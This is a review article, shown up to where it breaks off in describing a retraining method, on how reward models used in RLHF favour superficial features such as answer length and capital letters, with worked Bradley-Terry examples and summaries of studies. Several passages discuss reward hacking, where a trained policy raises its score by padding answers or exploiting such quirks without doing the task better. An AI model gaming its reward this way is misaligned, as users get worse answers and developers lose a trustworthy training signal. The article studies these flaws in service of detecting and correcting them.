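# Length and capitalisation biases in reward models: how superficial features raise the scores of wrong answers

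## What is a reward model, and when is its preference a bias?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, meant to predict how much people would like that answer. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. But people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a network can learn to predict those choices. Developers then use its scores to train chatbots and other language models.

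An answer's length, layout and capitalisation are superficial features because they can change while its content stays the same. If a reward model gives points for them anyway, it may score a wrong answer higher than a right one. To judge the experiments on this, readers need to know where the score comes from and what would count as a bias in it.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

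The reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave a set of preference pairs, in which one answer is chosen and the other rejected, so four answers produced six pairs and nine produced 36. The researchers then removed a language model's last layer, which produces the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the training target was noisy. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

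The method has changed little since then. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard setup as a language model whose output at the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word) serves as the score. The preference labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, so they often reflect a model's choices as well as, or instead of, people's.

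The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become probable. For each pair, it tries to make this quantity small:

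loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose a short correct answer scores 1.2 and a long wrong one scores 1.7. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that people will prefer the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. If the annotator chose the short correct answer, the loss for this pair is −log 0.38, or about 0.97. If the annotator chose the long wrong one, the loss is about 0.47. Training on the first choice moves the scores towards the correct order, while training on the second widens the wrong answer's lead.

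The loss does not depend on why the annotator chose an answer. Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good, but annotators chose the longer one 60% of the time. A network that could only count words would still predict these choices better than chance by scoring the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Any feature that helps predict the label can affect the score in this way.

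### Why only differences count

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.2 and 11.7, but the difference is still 0.5 and the prediction is still 0.62. The loss is the same for both versions, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores until answers written by the contractors averaged zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general result that adding any term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that does best in the final step of RLHF. A score of 1.7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 1.7 on a chemistry question doesn't necessarily mark a better answer than a 1.2 on a request for a poem.

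This limit comes from the habit of collecting comparisons one prompt at a time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require this, and argues that comparisons across prompts could improve the data. In practice, raw scores carry some information about how answers to different prompts compare. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. When they first subtracted a typical score for each prompt, human ratings of the kept answers' helpfulness were lower for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But training does not determine how scores compare across prompts, so the safe way to look for a bias is to compare answers to the same prompt.

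Doubling both scores in the example, however, keeps their order but widens the gap to 1, which raises the prediction to 0.73. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Only the order of the scores matters. In the example, the reward model favoured the wrong answer by only 62 to 38, but best-of-n returns it whenever the draw consists of these two answers.

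PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, does change the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a limit on how far it moves in one update. Developers usually add a second restraint, the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The policy then tries to maximise

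average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026.

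Rafailov and colleagues give a closed form for the best possible policy under this objective, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(score/β). If the starting model is equally likely to produce the two answers in the example, the trained policy would produce the long wrong answer about 2.7 times as often as the short correct one with β at 0.5, and about 148 times as often with β at 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small gap in score can therefore make the policy almost certain to choose the higher-scoring answer over the other.

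Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on that formula. Solving it for the score gives β times the log of how many times more likely the answer has become since the start of training, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, and a quirk in the pairs can enter it through the same loss.

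All of these methods are prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. Formal definitions are narrower. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor performance on that goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as the trained policy doing worse than the policy it started from. By that standard, a chatbot that learned to pad its answers but stayed just as useful would not count, although most people would probably say it had gamed the score. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, does class verbosity (extra words that add no content) as a form of hacking that exploits the surface of the text.

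Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed the general pattern in an early experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised outputs to score higher on the small models, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO in others. The large model's score for those outputs rose at first but later fell.

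### When a preference is a bias

A reward model that scores longer answers higher is not necessarily biased. Someone who asks how to file a tax return probably wants the steps, and a model that scored a one-line reply just as highly would be a poor predictor of what people like. A preference for lists may also be reasonable in how-to guides, whose readers may well like them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measured how lists affect scores from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Turning an answer into a list raised its score by an average of 2.30 when the prompt asked for an everyday how-to guide, and by 0.02, effectively nothing, on a broad mix of prompts.

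Calling a reward model's preference a bias requires some standard of what people would want on reflection. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy call a preference for a feature a bias when the reward model on average gives a higher score to the version with the feature, but a judge picks that version less than half the time. They used a strong language model as the judge, in place of people. Triple spaces between words met both conditions for prompts about political opinions, and readers are unlikely to want them. For subtler features, whether the preference counts as a bias depends on how closely the judge's choices match those people would make.

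Lamparth and colleagues define spurious features more abstractly. A feature is spurious if the answer's true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all the answer's other listed features are known. They acknowledge that length does not fit this definition neatly. A fuller answer is often a better one, so length carries some information about quality and can count as relevant.

Length bias is a change in score caused by an answer's length when its correctness and content stay the same. Capitalisation bias is a change in score caused by upper or lower case when the words stay the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard for length. It requires only that length make no difference to the scores of equally correct answers, "not global length neutrality". By this standard, penalising length is as much a bias as rewarding it.

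The two definitions are not equally easy to apply. A one-line program can capitalise an answer without changing its words, but lengthening an answer means adding words, which nearly always add some content, such as an example or a hedge. The "same content" condition can therefore be met exactly for capitals but only approximately for length. However, capitals affect tone. Many readers dislike a page of them, so a reward model that gives such a page a lower score may be predicting those readers' preferences correctly.

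### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence for a bias is a correlation, such as longer answers getting higher scores across a large collection. The correlation describes what selecting from those answers by score would favour, but it doesn't show what the reward model responds to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give an example involving sentiment. If the negative texts in a collection also contain more typos, comparing average scores will show a large effect of sentiment even for a reward model that is insensitive to it. A correlation with length could mislead in the same way if the longer answers were also more accurate. Pooling answers to different prompts makes the problem worse, since scores can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt.

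Counterfactual pairs are stronger evidence. Each pair consists of two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. If nothing else differs, any change in score is caused by that feature, and the average change over many pairs measures the size of the effect. However, researchers usually ask a language model to do the rewriting, and Reber and colleagues found that such models also make unwanted changes, such as fixing typos. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both have had their typos fixed, so the effects of the unwanted changes tend to cancel. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. That is a strong assumption for length, because a model may add facts when it expands an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

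Even a clean counterfactual effect is weak evidence that a reward model ranks answers wrongly. A bonus of 0.3 for capitals changes no ranking if the correct answer leads by 2. The change in score may also be deserved. In *reWordBench*, a benchmark that makes small edits to reward models' inputs, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer wrapped in quotation marks. The meaning is the same but the style is arguably worse, so a lower score could be fair. For this reason, they mainly test rankings. If both answers get the quotation marks, a fair deduction applies to both and the order should hold. However, such a test also misses a bias that adds the same amount to both answers.

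The third grade matters most to anyone who relies on the scores, because here a superficial feature causes a wrong answer to outscore a right one. Showing that the feature is the cause requires a control. In the running example, the long wrong answer leads by 1.7 to 1.2, but that lead alone doesn't show that length caused the error. Suppose an editor cuts the wrong answer down to its bare claim and its score falls to 0.9. Then the extra words added 0.8, which was enough to overcome the correct answer's lead of 0.3, so length caused the error. If the short version still scores 1.7, the reward model scored the claim itself too highly, and length was not the cause. A wrong answer overtakes a right one when the feature's effect is larger than the lead the right answer had without it, so a small lead is easier to reverse.

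Fein and colleagues built this control into their test. For each of a set of grade-school maths problems, they took a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. Because the padding goes on the correct answer, a reward model that penalises length will make new mistakes, while one that rewards length will appear to improve. To expose a bias towards longer answers, researchers have to pad the wrong answer instead. Because researchers construct the pairs, the test shows that a feature can reverse a ranking, but not how often such pairs occur among the answers a policy writes.

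## Do reward models favour long answers for their length?

Reward models trained in 2023 gave longer answers higher scores on average, but it is much less clear that length itself was the reason. Longer answers also tend to contain more information, and researchers who try to separate length from the features that accompany it find a smaller effect than the early correlations suggest.

### The early correlations

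Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. They used it to score 4,000 answers from a language model and plotted the scores against length. They called the correlation strong, but their appendix reports modest Pearson coefficients of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for set-ups based on three different language models. A straight-line relationship with length therefore accounts for 15%, 8% and 3% of the variation in scores (the squares of the coefficients).

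These figures appear to pool answers to different prompts, whose scores are not strictly comparable. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by sampling eight answers to each prompt, measuring the correlation between length and score within each set, and averaging the results. Their reward models were trained on three datasets, and all started from a Llama language model with 7 billion parameters.

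| Dataset | Source of the choices | Mean answer length (tokens) | Longer answer chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (question answering) | Human annotators | 169 | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on a forum | 236 | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversation) | Automatic, from prompts asking for better or worse answers | 45 | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

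The WebGPT correlation of 0.72 is high considering that the annotators preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. If scores and lengths both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that the longer of two answers scored higher about 76% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the eight sampled answers are not the ones the annotators saw. But a gap in this direction is expected from a model that relies on little but length, since it would rank the longer answer first every time.

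Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they followed individual pairs through training. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close together, so the reward model had learned little about them. When it scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was nearly always the longer one. When they added pairs whose rejected answer came from a different prompt, the WebGPT correlation halved to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. At least part of the original correlation therefore did not help the model predict people's choices.

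### Is length the cause?

To find out whether length itself raises the score, researchers need counterfactual pairs, meaning answers that differ only in length, but lengthening an answer usually also changes what it says. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) compares this to editing a photograph, where changing a person's hairstyle can also change their apparent gender.

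An edit can also change the quality of the writing, which is why Reber and colleagues rewrite every answer twice. In their method, RATE, GPT-4o expands a short answer y into a long version L and then shortens L into a new short version S. A single rewrite would measure the effect of length as

s(L) − s(y)

while RATE uses

s(L) − s(S)

For an answer that starts out long, the rewriter shortens first and expands second.

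In one example, a forum answer about the controls in shooting games begins its sentences in lower case and scores 0.117. A longer rewrite scores 0.155. A second short version, with normal capitals and smoother sentences, scores 0.147. The longer rewrite beats this version by less than 0.01, so most of its 0.038 gain over the original was a reward for better writing rather than for length.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly sampled forum answers rewritten in this way. The single-rewrite comparison favours the longer text in all eight, by an average of 0.019, while the double-rewrite comparison favours it in five, by an average of 0.002. Eight examples are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show that a single rewrite can easily mislead.

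Reber and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive. Length should have little effect on its scores, so they could be fairly sure that the right estimate was near zero. They ran the classifier on collections in which more and more of the long reviews were positive. The gap between the average scores of long and short reviews grew, making length appear to matter more. The single-rewrite estimate started near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

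They then tested several leading reward models from 2024, using forum answers and film reviews. The simple comparison of long and short texts gave much larger estimates of length's effect than RATE did. They concluded that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations". Developers had built one of the models, OffsetBias, to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier model, FsfairX. RATE measured a smaller improvement over FsfairX than the simple comparison did.

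RATE's estimates for length can include the effect of facts that the rewriter adds or drops, so a small estimate does not necessarily mean that length alone has little effect on the score. A reward model might raise the score for the new facts and lower it for the padding around them, and the two effects could cancel. An average can also hide a positive effect on some prompts and a negative one on others.

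Kim and colleagues look at rankings instead of average scores. Suppose a reward model scores answer A above answer B, and A is longer. They produce several shorter versions of A, for example by cutting filler and repeated sentences, and use a classifier to check that the meaning hasn't changed. If the reward model scores B above a shortened version, they call this a preference flip. They label the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip.

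This test comes closer to the practical question, because a change in ranking alters which answer a developer keeps. But it rewrites each answer only once, so changes in style can still affect the result. Almost any edit might also reverse the order of two nearly tied answers. To interpret the flip rate, it would help to know how often edits that don't change the length also reverse the ranking.

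### Length as a stand-in for information

Perhaps long answers score well simply because they say more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop this idea for language models that act as judges. They split the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whether the answer is correct, consistent and free of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Measured this way, it rises with the word count. On this view, length affects the judge's choice mainly because longer answers carry more information.

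Hu and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, using it both to write answers and to judge them. When two normal answers are compared, each should win 50% of the time. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than normal ones, although their measured information was similar. But when the researchers asked for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the normal ones, which beat the concise ones.

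The copied answers are good evidence that GPT-4's judgements did not depend on word count alone, but they are an extreme case. An answer that repeats itself three times is easy to notice, while a few redundant sentences might pass as thoroughness. The theory is also hard to refute. When an answer loses to another with the same entropy, Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to lower desirability, but they don't measure desirability separately. Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness, since a digression can be highly unpredictable.

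These experiments used a prompted judge, so they don't show that a reward model trained on comparisons behaves the same way. A similar pattern appears in rubric scoring, where an answer earns points for meeting a list of criteria. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present in the answer. Among answers to the same prompt, length correlated with meeting these criteria but not with meeting criteria that require something to be absent. The rubric wasn't written to reward length, but a longer answer has more chances to include what the criteria require.

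If longer answers score higher only because they contain more information, the effect is not length bias in the strict sense, but it may still be a fault. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt that asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The longer answer may well have contained more information, but the people who compared the two did not want it.

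### A curve instead of a straight line

A correlation coefficient measures how closely length and score follow a straight line, and several early correction methods assumed that the relation was linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead estimated its shape from the data. They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from the HH dataset, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They then trained a much smaller network, given only the number of tokens in an answer, to output a number that correlated as closely as possible with the reward model's score.

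The fitted curve rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, it becomes much flatter and in some cases slopes slightly downwards. A single estimate of how much each extra token raises the score would therefore be too low for short answers and too high for long ones.

Since the small network's only input is length, its curve still mixes the effect of length with that of content. If longer answers scored higher because they contained more information, we would expect the curve to bend. A 20-token reply often leaves the question half answered, so the next 50 tokens may add a lot, whereas a 400-token answer has usually covered the main points. The bend might also help explain why RATE found such small effects, if most of the texts in that study were already long enough to fall on the flat part of the curve.

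Zhao and colleagues also split their test pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. People chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The Qwen reward model agreed with people on 80.7% of those pairs, but on only 56.9% of the pairs where people chose the shorter answer. For the Gemma model, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

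A reward model that predicts preferences sensibly can still show some gap of this kind. If people usually choose longer answers, a model that takes length into account will do better on the pairs that follow the pattern than on the exceptions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's true preferences may depend on length. But a score below 50% means that the Gemma model misranked more than half of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. That is a serious defect for a developer who wants concise answers, whatever its cause.

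### What an extra token is worth

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured the effect of small differences in length to check that length did not explain their results on social bias. They tested five well-known reward models from 2024, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One task gave the models two short descriptions of a situation, and the correct choice was the more pleasant one.

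For each reward model, they fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of ranking the correct description first = β₀ + β₁ × (its length in tokens − the other's length)

The coefficient β₁ gives the change in log-odds for each extra token, and β₀ gives the accuracy the model would have if both descriptions were equally long. All five models favoured the longer description, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14. Five extra tokens would raise a 50% chance of picking the longer description to between about 59% and 67%, which is a substantial effect for descriptions of roughly 15 words.

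Yet the estimated accuracy at equal length was almost the same as the actual accuracy. The largest change was from 54.4% to 56.5%. The two descriptions had nearly the same average length, 14.4 and 14.7 words, so the preference for longer text favoured the correct description about as often as the incorrect one, and its effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect length bias, because a reward model can rank many individual pairs by length and still have the same average accuracy as one that ignores it.

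The size of the coefficient probably depends on the task. Accuracy was near chance, between 42% and 59%, partly because of an odd prompt, which asked whether "the following situation" was pleasant and was followed by the description as the answer. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez asked for a description of a pleasant situation instead, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%. The regression used the first prompt, which gave the models little besides surface features on which to base a score. It also did not hold content fixed, so part of the coefficient may reflect what the extra words described.

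Length mattered much less when the options clearly differed in content. In another task, the reward models compared an unrelated sentence with one that followed from the context but expressed a stereotype. Four of the five models preferred the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. The unrelated sentences were shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4, so a preference for length could have explained this, but adjusting for length hardly changed the results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced the unrelated sentences with others that matched the relevant ones in length, the preference for relevance became slightly stronger.

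These two tasks suggest that length can decide a comparison when a reward model detects little difference in content, but has little effect when the difference is obvious. That would still matter a great deal in practice, because two answers from the same language model are often similar in quality.

### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

The evidence on newer reward models is thinner, and much of it is again correlational. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced eight open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which did better than much larger models on seven benchmarks. Fein and colleagues describe the Skywork models they tested as trained to have no length bias. Even so, they found rank correlations between length and score on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, of 0.27 for the 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama and 0.30 for the one based on Qwen.

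These figures are overall correlations, while Singhal and colleagues' 0.55 to 0.72 compare answers to the same prompt, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has halved. Shen and colleagues' coefficients from 2023 are a closer match, and the newer figures fall within their range of 0.18 to 0.39. The datasets differ, so the bias may have changed, but the comparison gives no sign of a large drop.

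*PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset for training chatbots, gives a similar figure. A reward model scored five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the overall correlation between length and score was 0.31. The chosen answers were on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five scored highest for 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right, but if length had no connection with the score, the longest answer would score highest only 20% of the time. The answers were also around 5,000 characters long, well past the point where Zhao and colleagues' curve levels off, so the same reward model might respond more strongly to length among short replies.

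These correlations don't show how the newer models respond to length when the content stays the same. A model that penalises padding could still show a positive correlation across a benchmark if the longer answers there are also the better ones. Fein and colleagues did find, in controlled tests on maths answers, that the effect of length can reverse.

Some evidence that length itself raises scores comes from process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the whole answer. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that these models have a strong length bias, giving longer steps higher scores even when the logic is unchanged. This isolates length better than the correlations do, although a longer explanation of the same logic may also be easier to follow.

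A method called FLIP may be less prone to favouring long answers. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes FLIP, in which a language model reads an answer and tries to reconstruct the instruction that led to it. The closer the reconstruction is to the real instruction, the higher the score. Extra words help only if they make the instruction easier to guess, and off-topic padding should make it harder. Language models trained with FLIP improved on every benchmark tested, and their answers did not become noticeably longer. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because stable length during training does not show how FLIP would score an answer that restates the question at length. Such an answer might make the instruction very easy to reconstruct.

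## Does writing in capitals change the score?

Capitalisation should be easier to test than length, because changing it leaves the words the same, but few researchers have tested it on reward models. They found that capitals can raise or lower a score, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking, but their results don't show how often this happens with ordinary answers.

### From letters to codes

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a numerical code from a fixed vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the codes for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, including 2182 for "love", 7377 for "Love" and 61792 for "LOVE". Each code points to its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. The codes don't link the three forms, so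 the network has to learn from the contexts they appear in that they mean nearly the same thing.

Writing an answer in capitals also often makes it slightly longer in tokens, although its word count stays the same. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, show that the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". It splits "UNBELIEVABLY" into six pieces, and the tokenizer for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model splits it into seven. With the tokenizer for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, putting a whole text in capitals raised the token count by 7.7%.

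Reward models shouldn't necessarily ignore case, since capitals distinguish "US" from "us" and often signal emphasis. But a change of case shouldn't move the score by more than readers would think it deserves.

### Scores for single words

Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models that ranked highly in January 2025 to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each answer is a single token, so comparing two forms of the same word shows how the form alone changes the score. The highest-scoring answers for two of the models, both from the same developer, include several words in more than one form.

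| Reward model | Word | Lower case | Initial capital | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | love | 4.34 | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | wonder | 4.09 | 4.19 | 4.03 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | love | 2.28 | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | opportunity | 2.41 | 2.64 | not listed |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | freedom | 3.36 | 3.27 | not listed |

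In the Gemma model, "LOVE" scores 0.22 higher than "love", so the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that people would prefer the capitalised version 55% of the time. In the Llama model, the difference is 0.97, which gives 72%. But capitals do not always raise the score. "WONDER" scores below both "Wonder" and "wonder", and "freedom" scores slightly higher than "Freedom".

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Most words have two tokens in these vocabularies, one for use after a space and one for use without it. In the Gemma model, the two tokens for "love" score 4.34 and 4.31, a difference of 0.03 that has nothing to do with case. The gap between "love" and "Love" is only about twice that difference, while the lead of "LOVE" is about seven times that difference.

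A lead of that size can reverse a ranking. The Gemma model gives "felicity" 4.47, above "love" but below "LOVE". The Llama model gives "imagination" 2.84, also between its scores for "love" and "LOVE". Neither reversal is an error, because the question has no right answer, but the same thing could happen to a correct and an incorrect answer whose scores were this close.

It isn't clear why "LOVE" scores so highly. Christian and colleagues found that eight of the ten models tended to score more common words higher on this question, and five still did when the analysis controlled for how positive the words were. This preference should favour "love", presumably the more common form, so it doesn't explain the result. Capitals may suit an enthusiastic answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, in which case the reward models could be predicting people's taste correctly.

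Christian and colleagues did not set out to study capitalisation, and a list of the top-scoring words is poor evidence of how capitals usually affect scores. "HOPE" and "JOY" appear on the Gemma model's list in capitals but not in lower case, but if capitals lowered a word's score enough, its capitalised form would not be on the list.

### Do capitals attract attention?

Capitals might affect scores by changing which words a model draws on most. When a language model processes a token, it combines information from the other tokens, giving each an attention weight. Dillitzer and colleagues tested whether capitals change these weights in nine language models, including two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

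Researchers used questions whose correct answer appears in the prompt, either as one of several options or inside a passage. They put that answer in capitals, left the rest in lower case, and measured the share of attention the answer received in the model's last layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose by about 2 percentage points on average, and on one set of science questions it rose from 6.1% to 8.2%. The other ordinary language models also shifted attention towards the capitalised answer.

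Splitting words into more tokens could explain some of this, because the measure sums attention over all of the answer's tokens. Dillitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the test on sentences where capitals left the number of tokens unchanged, and the share still rose by 0.54 points. However, they also report that the token codes stayed the same, in which case the model would have received identical input and the attention could not have changed.

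Capitals on the correct answer also raised accuracy, sometimes by a lot. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, Mistral 7B went from 29.8% to 45.1% and Llama 3.1 8B from 29.6% to 44.4%. The capitals may have worked as a hint, since they always marked the right option, and a model that picked whatever stood out would have gained too. The study could have tested this by capitalising one wrong option, but none of its 15 case patterns did so.

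The effect of capitals seems to depend on contrast with the surrounding text. When Dillitzer and colleagues put the entire prompt in capitals, accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by no more than 1.5 points in any of the seven ordinary models. They also gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 neutral sentences and asked it to name the word that had received its main focus. It named the target word 12.6% of the time with normal case, 93.0% when only that word was in capitals, and 10.8% when the whole sentence was. A reward model might likewise respond differently to an answer with a few capitalised words and one written entirely in capitals.

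Capitals barely affected the two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Averaged over the study's three sets of questions, capitals raised the answer's share of attention by no more than 0.16 points, and accuracy mostly stayed within half a point of its starting value. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the thinking phase filters out surface features such as case.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The attention measurements were taken before the models had generated anything, so thinking could not yet have had an effect. The correct answer also received very little attention to begin with. On the science questions, its share in Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose from 0.6% to 0.9%, a larger proportional increase than Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 3.4% to 4.4%. The reasoning models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 3.7% and 0.3% before any change of case, which left almost no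 room for a fall. Those scores are worse than guessing, which suggests that the test failed to capture the models' answers.

This evidence is about language models in general. A reward model may inherit this sensitivity from the language model it is built on, but training on preferences could strengthen or weaken it. We also can't predict from extra attention whether a score will rise or fall. Alternating case, as in "tArGeT", drew even more attention to the correct answer than full capitals did, yet it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to about 21%.

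### A direct test on safety data

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) ran the most direct test of capitals on reward models in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They trained reward models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on two public datasets of preference pairs about safety, Anthropic's HH and Peking University's BeaverTails. They then had Llama 3 70B rewrite the chosen answers in 512 test pairs from each dataset, putting every harmful word in capitals. Three other rewrites padded the answer, repeated its harmful words or misspelled them.

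They measured the effect as a percentage fall in correct rankings:

fall = 100 × (correct before − correct after) / correct before

Only the preferred answer was rewritten in capitals, so a fall in accuracy means that the rewrite lowered the scores of some preferred answers enough for them to lose. A reward model that gave points for capitals would do better on this test. The test can't show whether capitals raise the score of a bad answer. It also can't distinguish a bias against capitals from a fair deduction for shouting, which would apply only to the preferred answer.

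Pathmanathan and Huang show the falls in a chart but don't give the figures in the text. They do print the scores for one pair of answers to a question about manipulating people. The second column of scores in their table is headed "Rejected Reward", but the pattern across their examples suggests that it holds the retrained reward model's scores.

| Answer | Original reward model | Retrained reward model (probable) |
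|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1.71 | 2.09 |
| Chosen, with some words in capitals | −0.34 | 1.47 |
| Rejected | 1.45 | 1.92 |

The original reward model scores the chosen answer 0.26 points higher than the rejected one. Writing the chosen answer in capitals lowers its score by 2.05 points, leaving it 1.80 points behind. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its predicted chance of being preferred drops from 56% to 14%.

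Case may not have caused the whole drop. The rewrite also put a word of the user's question in capitals, so the two scores are for slightly different prompts and are not strictly comparable. Llama 3 also capitalised some harmless words, including "reinforcement" and "deals". Still, a 2-point change from case alone would be far larger than any change in the single-word scores, and a much weaker effect could have reversed the chosen answer's small lead.

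### Retraining on the reward model's own mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang's remedy, REFORM, uses the reward model to find answers that it scores wrongly, then trains a new reward model on them. They start with the 5% of training pairs that the original model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs most influence what it learns.

For each pair, the method generates a new answer that should count as good but gets a low score. A policy trained to write preferred answers proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the text with each one added. The method favours tokens that give the text a low score but are still likely under the policy, so that the text remains readable. It repeats this until the answer is complete. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours high-scoring tokens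 instead.

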